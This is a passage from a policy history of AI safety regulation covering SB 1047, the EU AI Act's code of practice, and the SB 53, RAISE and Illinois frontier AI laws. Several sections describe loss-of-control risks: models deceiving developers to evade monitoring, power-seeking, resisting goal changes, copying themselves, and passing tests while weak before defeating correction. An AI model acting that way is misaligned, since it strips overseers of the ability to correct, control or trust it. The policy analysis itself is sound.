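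With Congress stalled, the safety community made its most ambitious attempt at a law in Sacramento. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to write it and then campaigning for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

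The bill borrowed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order and added a second test, that training had cost more than $100 million. In its final form, developers of such models would have had to:

- write and publish a safety plan, and follow it;
- be able to shut down a model under their control completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one;
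- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- leave employees free to report dangers to the authorities.

Critical harms meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The harm could come from weapons, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, or a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. That last category made loss of control something a court could rule on. Like Biden's order, the bill did not use the word "extinction".

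Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm researchers and start-ups that build on freely released models. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight other Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Critics also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might sell safety services to AI developers, and Hendrycks gave up his stake.

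Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who by then ran an AI company it would have covered. Anthropic asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

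The fight over SB 1047 tested companies in a way the 2023 signatures could not, because it forced them to take sides on specific clauses. OpenAI did badly on this test, because Altman had asked the Senate for licences and his company now opposed a bill that required none. OpenAI said safety rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, which was consistent with Altman's testimony, but in August 2024 Congress was nowhere near passing any. Anthropic's conditional support and Musk's endorsement are harder to reconcile with the theory that the industry was cynical.

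Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he objected to the bill's threshold, writing that a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

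The first objection would justify a broader law than Wiener's. The second is essentially what IBM's Montgomery told the Senate in May 2023, that governments should regulate what people do with AI. Neither objection implies that a catastrophe is impossible. Newsom had other reasons to hesitate, since he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He asked Li and two other academics to help the state design better safeguards, and a year later he signed a narrower bill, also by Wiener.

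## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, 2021 to July 2026

On 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nearly 1,000 people joined an online meeting to begin writing detailed rules for the most capable AI models sold in Europe. The European Union could work on details because its binding law, the AI Act, had entered into force that August. The European Commission had designed the Act to make products safe, and its April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules during almost three years of talks.

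### A law about uses

Under the 2021 proposal, a company's duties depended on the purpose for which it sold an AI system. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to make suppliers of "high-risk" systems test and document them before sale. High-risk systems included software that ranks job applicants and AI used as a safety component in machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states in its first article that it aims to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of AI that people can trust. Kayser-Bril points out that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

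A model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, did not fit this scheme because it had no single purpose. OpenAI could supply it to thousands of businesses, each of which would have been responsible for its own use of the model.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned to close this gap. It argued in Brussels that if the law exempted the developer of a model, small European companies that built on the model would be responsible for faults they could not see or fix. This argument did not depend on the risk of extinction. The institute also runs a website that sets out the Act and its supporting documents. Risto Uuk, its head of EU policy and research, writes a newsletter on the Act every two weeks.

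National governments took up the subject in November 2021, at first mainly to exempt general-purpose systems. In December 2022 their ministers agreed that some of the high-risk duties should apply to these systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but that can't explain the change, because officials had already prepared the text. The institute had asked for the change beforehand and may have influenced it, but the timing doesn't show that it persuaded any particular government.

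### Parliament, von der Leyen and three governments

ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament. In June 2023 it voted to make developers of "foundation models" identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. People on both sides of the argument about extinction wanted such rules. The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, who both thought fears of extinction distracted from real harm, had urged legislators that April not to exempt general-purpose AI. In a later position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp criticised the attention paid to superintelligence, partly because "highly capable models already demand urgent governance".

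The negotiations also tested whether companies that warned of extinction would accept binding rules. On 24 May 2023, the day he met Sunak in Downing Street, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's law but might leave Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat on 26 May and signed the extinction statement on 30 May. In June, TIME published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Critics would expect this of a company that preferred statements to laws, although OpenAI had taken that position before the public letters of 2023 and later signed the EU's code, including its safety chapter.

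On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She concluded that Europe should set limits on AI, help to govern it internationally and guide innovation. She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, much as Sunak did that autumn, and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. She asked legislators to finish the AI Act quickly but did not ask them to add anything about extinction.

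Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she "pushed for watering down much of the AI Act". For the most capable models, however, the law became stricter. Her Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for them, but the text that negotiators agreed three months after the speech included some. The Commission did not propose delaying and softening other parts of the Act until November 2025.

The most serious resistance came from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM had made a similar argument about regulating applications to the US Senate in May. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and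 Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to Mistral.

Negotiators reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. That is a fair description of the rules for ordinary models, compared with Parliament's version. But France, Germany and Italy lost on their main point, because the deal imposed legal duties, backed by fines, on developers of the most capable models.

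### Systemic risk in the final text

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model carries "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

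The Act counts a risk as systemic if it meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

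Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add smaller models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, above this threshold but below the one in Biden's executive order, which was ten times higher.

The EU AI Act's clearest reference to losing control of AI is in *Recital 110*. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but impose no duties. Recital 110 first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

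Those last words also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had joined five weeks before the December deal. The recital then lists easier access to weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect the physical world, and models that copy themselves. Biden's executive order had listed the same four dangers in the same sequence, in its clause on the test results that companies had to hand over.

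The shared vocabulary is stronger evidence of borrowing than usual, because the drafters acknowledged that they had looked abroad and both likely models date from the weeks before the deal. The AI safety community's ideas therefore probably entered this part of EU law second-hand. Safety researchers had worked for Britain's taskforce before Bletchley, and RAND staff had reportedly supplied drafts for that section of Biden's order, so the wording could have reached Brussels without either group lobbying there.

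Recital 110 does not mention extinction. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that harms a whole city, field of activity or community.

### The people who wrote the code

The Act leaves the details of how developers can meet these duties to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the careers of all 13 experts.

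| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, who studied algorithmic bias and then standards for frontier AI at Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, who helped to build the UK institute's technical teams |
| Reducing risks by technical means | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, lead writer of Bengio's international report; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK institute |
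| Companies' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung, formerly deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI; Anka Reuel, a researcher on AI governance at Stanford |

At least five of the nine (Bengio, Privitera, Rajkumar, Zacherl and Anderljung) had worked for the UK institute, on the international report or at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Rajkumar was the researcher Michelle Donelan recruited when her department had only one specialist in frontier AI. The overlap is strong evidence that the Commission relied on the same small group of people as the UK government had.

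Legislators had put loss of control into Recital 110 before the Commission chose Bengio, so he did not bring the idea into the EU's rules. Bareis and colleagues reasonably cite his appointment as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy. Three influential members of the European Parliament worried instead about the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

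The chairs presented a first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). In their covering letter, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues asked for comments within two weeks. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July.

### Where loss of control appears

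A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to follow it. Before putting a model on the market, it must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the result is acceptable. If the result is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again. CSET notes that companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
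- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the four are in an appendix to the chapter. The appendix describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. These come directly from the instrumental convergence argument, which is that such behaviour is useful for almost any goal. No earlier official text in Britain, the United States or the EU had turned so much of that argument into specific things for companies to check.

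Two other features of the code, company safety frameworks and forecasting, also have roots in the safety community. ARC Evals, the testing group that had advised Britain's taskforce, promoted such frameworks in September 2023, and Anthropic published one that month. The Princeton researchers saw forecasting as one of the community's characteristic activities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher tier of risk than any of their existing ones. They may express this estimate as a probability distribution and draw on surveys and combined forecasts.

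The code still lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the company must justify them. The safety chapter applies to very few companies. The chairs assumed that it would cover five to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed the threshold.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act but has to prove its compliance in another way.

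A company's signature on the code is weak evidence that it believes AI could end humanity. Cohere signed, although its head, Aidan Gomez, had called debating extinction an absurd use of time. Many of the smaller signatories have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. Signing also brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, which would appeal to a company whatever it thought about losing control of AI.

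### Industry, rights groups and the safety community

Companies that develop models had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified this in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that the code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which interviewed participants and obtained companies' lobbying papers, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list.

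About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and participants said they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings they had to send in questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said rights groups and other non-profits got a single workshop, after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

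Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be true, because the companies were a minority in the large meetings but also had small meetings with the chairs that other participants did not attend.

Safety organisations were mostly in the same position as the rights groups. Uuk told the investigators that the Commission, in trying to be friendly to business, was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". The safety organisations' advantage was that people who shared their concerns drafted the code. The investigators were looking for corporate influence, so their findings are a poor guide to how often safety organisations met officials or what they asked for.

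In the second draft of the code, the chairs separated systemic risks, such as nuclear threats and loss of human oversight, from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. In their papers, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the chairs to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the weaker category. In the third draft, discrimination was in the weaker category and loss of control was still listed as a systemic risk.

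This is part of the evidence that would be needed to show that talk of catastrophe pushes out protection against present harms. A protection was weakened between drafts after the companies asked for the change, but nobody is on record as giving extinction as the reason. The companies argued that the draft went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation. The Act's definition also supported them, because it covers risks specific to the most capable models, and even a small, cheap program can discriminate against job applicants. The final code still expects companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, in addition to the four risks they must always assess.

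Companies fought hardest over copyright. A source at a non-profit working on AI governance said companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". By the third draft, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright had become a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk. This fits the argument of Loi, Müller and Spielkamp that companies accept rules about distant catastrophe more readily than rules that threaten their profits now.

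Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the code. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received privileged access near the end of the drafting.

The Commission also faced a dispute over conflicts of interest because it had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. The think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory prepared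 a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically amount to a conflict, but might be a democratic problem. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and summarised comments, which is a smaller role than drafting but could affect what the drafters read.

Three of the four signs of reliance are therefore present in Brussels. The Commission sought the safety community's advice, commissioned people from that community to lead the drafting, and published a code containing several of its proposals. Evidence of the fourth sign, staff placement, is weaker because the chairs were outside experts. In a closing statement, the chairs complained that the AI Office had too few specialists and asked for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited the UK institute as a model, praising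 its higher pay and its recruiting trips to California.

### How Spanish newspapers covered the Act

*Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the press in a member state covered the Act. Two researchers at the University of La Laguna in Spain collected 306 items about the Act published between January 2020 and August 2024 in four Spanish news outlets, El País, El Mundo, El Español and El Diario. After removing duplicates and fragments, they used software to help them label passages by theme, and applied theme labels 3,965 times.

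"Risks" was the most common theme, with 488 labels, just ahead of legal implications and human rights. Existential and philosophical risks received 32 labels, or 0.8% of the total, compared with 277 for privacy, 199 for bias, 159 for disinformation and 135 for effects on employment. Probably fewer than 32 labels concerned the fear of extinction, because the category also includes philosophical questions.

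In the earlier Spanish study of AI news in general, risks to humanity appeared in up to 5.6% of texts. Because one figure counts passages and the other counts whole texts, they can't be compared directly, but both suggest that most coverage left the subject out. Spanish news mainly presented the Act as a law about privacy, discrimination and other familiar problems, even though its drafters were adding rules on the loss of control over AI.

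Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez also found more passages about corporate lobbying (79) than about digital rights campaigners (62). El Diario often quoted rights groups, while El Español named none. The researchers report that the coders agreed completely, but only after several rounds of discussion, which is weaker evidence that the coding is reliable than agreement between people working separately. They interpret the greater attention to lobbying as a sign that coverage favoured companies, although an article about lobbying may well be hostile to the lobbyists.

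### What the 2026 amendment postponed

By the time the Commission published the code, it had begun to talk less about protecting rights and more about competitiveness. On 19 November 2025 it proposed an amendment to simplify the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, and national governments followed on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

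The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says those rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce them.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
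| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The long delay applies only to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Developers of general-purpose models kept their duties, and the Commission gained full powers to investigate and enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The amendment also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built by the same corporate group as the model they run on. The Commission no longer needs a formal implementing act to approve a code of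 practice, because signing a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

The amendment delays rules for hiring software while rules on loss of control apply, but the reasons legislators gave don't suggest that they now put catastrophe ahead of discrimination. In the same amendment, they banned AI systems that create images of child abuse or sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for general-purpose models were also easier to keep on schedule because they involved one regulator in Brussels, a finished code and a handful of large companies to supervise. The 2021 proposal centred on high-risk systems and had no rules for general-purpose models, but the high-risk rules will now start more than two years after the general-purpose ones.

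## Setbacks and new allies, January 2025 to August 2026

While the EU was drafting its code, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to tell the US government about their largest models, and the clause about models that evade human control no longer applied. In Britain, the Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that it had not delivered them a year later. Meanwhile, the warning that AI could end humanity gained supporters who had taken no part in the letters of 2023, including conservative Republicans and more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

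### Paris and Delhi

JD Vance, the new vice president, told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a very large company asks for safety rules, since the rules may protect the company rather than the public. Critics of the industry had made the same argument about regulatory capture in 2023. Vance said he was not dismissing every safety concern, and he did not claim that people could never lose control of AI.

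About sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted more attention to the dangers, called the summit a missed opportunity. The declaration contained very little of the safety agenda, so its text is better evidence that the agenda had lost favour than the two refusals are. Many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, and the new declaration dropped that warning.

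The hosts had also changed the summit's name, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, India, in February 2026. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, sent his deputy, David Lammy, to lead the delegation to Delhi. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) quotes a source who called Lammy "the other minister who gets it", which suggests that few ministers did.

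Starmer's ministers still believed that very powerful AI was coming. Peter Kyle, technology secretary until 2025, predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive before the 2029 election. But The Spectator found "little sense of urgency". It quoted Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who wrote that a government that really believed such AI was coming would treat it "like a national emergency".

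### Two institutes change their names

Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 critics had feared that attention to catastrophe would push out work on present harms, and now the government had dropped one of those harms, bias. But Kyle justified the change by national security and did not mention extinction. Testing for whether models could escape human control continued, and a year later, according to The Spectator, Britain had committed several hundred million pounds to this and other testing of models.

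The American institute lost more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is hard to demonstrate, because the argument that it could happen is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Even so, the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for more research on how to understand and control AI systems. Some of the safety community's technical work could therefore continue in Washington, as long as nobody presented it as a way to prevent human extinction.

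### Congress and the states

No federal AI law was likely, so state laws were the main threat to companies that wanted light regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The vote was a large defeat for the industry, but it is poor evidence that senators feared human extinction. They worried about children's safety online, musicians whose voices AI can copy, and the federal government overriding the states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, came out against the ban largely for the first two reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, came closest to the safety community's argument when she said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. She also admitted she had voted for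 the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

Trump tried again to limit state regulation, signing an executive order shortly before New York enacted its law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws. Until Congress or the courts acted, those laws stayed in force.

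The clearest sign of a new ally in Congress came in September 2025, when Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal. The two had proposed licensing in 2023. Their new bill would have required developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. Testers would estimate how likely each system was to escape control. The department would then propose to Congress a form of permanent oversight, which could include nationalisation. The bill also defined "artificial superintelligence", a term Biden's order did not use. Congress did not pass the bill. Hawley had long campaigned against large technology companies over children and jobs, so he could reach a position close to the safety community's without sharing its history or philosophy.

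### A book and a statement

In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked for a worldwide shutdown. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

Developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line. The book argues that they therefore cannot tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like sweet food and invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence might likewise want things nobody intended, and that people would be in its way. In their view, humanity would have no second try, because the superintelligence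 could defeat any attempt to correct it. They concluded that governments should agree by treaty to stop the work.

The comparison with evolution is the weakest step in the argument, because developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again, while evolution could not inspect its results or plan ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers run these tests while the system is still too weak to win, so passing them shows little about how it will behave once it is strong enough to.

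The title may also have put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to imagine a danger unlike any they have experienced. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers were studying how to get the general public to act, though, and a book that doesn't persuade most people can still persuade a few influential ones.

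In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 800 public figures had signed when it came out:

| Background | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| AI research | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
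| American right | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| American government | Susan Rice, national security adviser to Obama; Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| Royalty | Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, did not sign this one, and neither did Elon Musk. The difference between the two lists supports the view that executives would endorse a warning but not a demand that they stop.

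The institute's introduction to the statement mentioned the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity and threats to national security as well as extinction, so Bannon and Rice could sign for different reasons, as signatories of the pause letter had.

### ControlAI in Parliament

In December 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, began approaching politicians one at a time. Its staff wrote to members of the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, offering to brief them on extinction risk. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza. Its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. They declare this conflict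 of interest and say ControlAI commented on their draft.

About three full-time advisers did the work, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. For comparison, lgonza counts 246 parliamentarians who backed the climate campaign Zero Hour over five and a half years, and 87 MPs who backed a campaign for a referendum on the EU in about a year. lgonza puts ControlAI's share at roughly 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but seems to count devolved politicians among the supporters and not in the total. The 93 supporters at Westminster were about one in fifteen of its members.

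The post describes the campaign's supporters as recognising the risk of extinction, but the statement they signed reports only that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called that risk a global priority. A supporter could sign it without sharing that view. In the rest of the statement, the signatories praise specialised AI for helping growth, innovation and public services, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Conservative could sign largely to embarrass Labour, and a Labour MP could sign to hold ministers to their manifesto. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister under Sunak when the government declined to legislate.

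Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, had more than one aim. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that AI companies were racing towards something they admitted could be an existential threat. She also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development, and said serious investment in British AI would be one measure of success.

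Some of the supporters went further than signing. Two debates in the Lords followed. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help and backed by 11 MPs from three parties. It would give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require them to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. By early May the Commons had not considered the amendment.

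ControlAI had little access to the ministers who decide government policy. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group had, however, briefed the prime minister's office and given it a complete draft bill prepared with lawyers' help. Backbenchers cannot pass a law that ministers oppose, so the group's 125 supporters mattered mainly as a way to put pressure on ministers.

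### Three states, one definition

American states did pass AI laws. Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

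In California, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the kinds of conduct that count:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
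- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

New York's amended law uses the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The laws differ more in what companies must do.

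| | California | New York, as first passed | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
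| Takes effect | January 2026 | Replaced first | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The legal threshold, harm to about 50 people, is far below extinction. A gradual loss of control, spread over many small events, might not qualify, because the harm must come from a single incident. Still, state law includes the safety community's central fear, both in the third kind of conduct and in one of the events that companies must report. In that event, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The other reportable events all require that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened.

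Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's SB 53. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 53 had Anthropic's support and drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after that veto. To satisfy opponents, Wiener removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold, so that objection probably mattered less to him than how much the law demanded.

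New York's bill was stronger at first. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote it, told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he had sent the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing it. Encode and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. The New York State Senate also published a case for it that quoted the warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI" from the international report, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill, signing lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spending over $100,000 on digital advertisements.

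Hochul then crossed out the bill and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53, according to people who described the document to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The amended law dropped the audit, the ban on dangerous releases and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). But it also broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to just over 50. Hochul had used one safety-backed law to weaken another, in the plainest case of copied text in this history.

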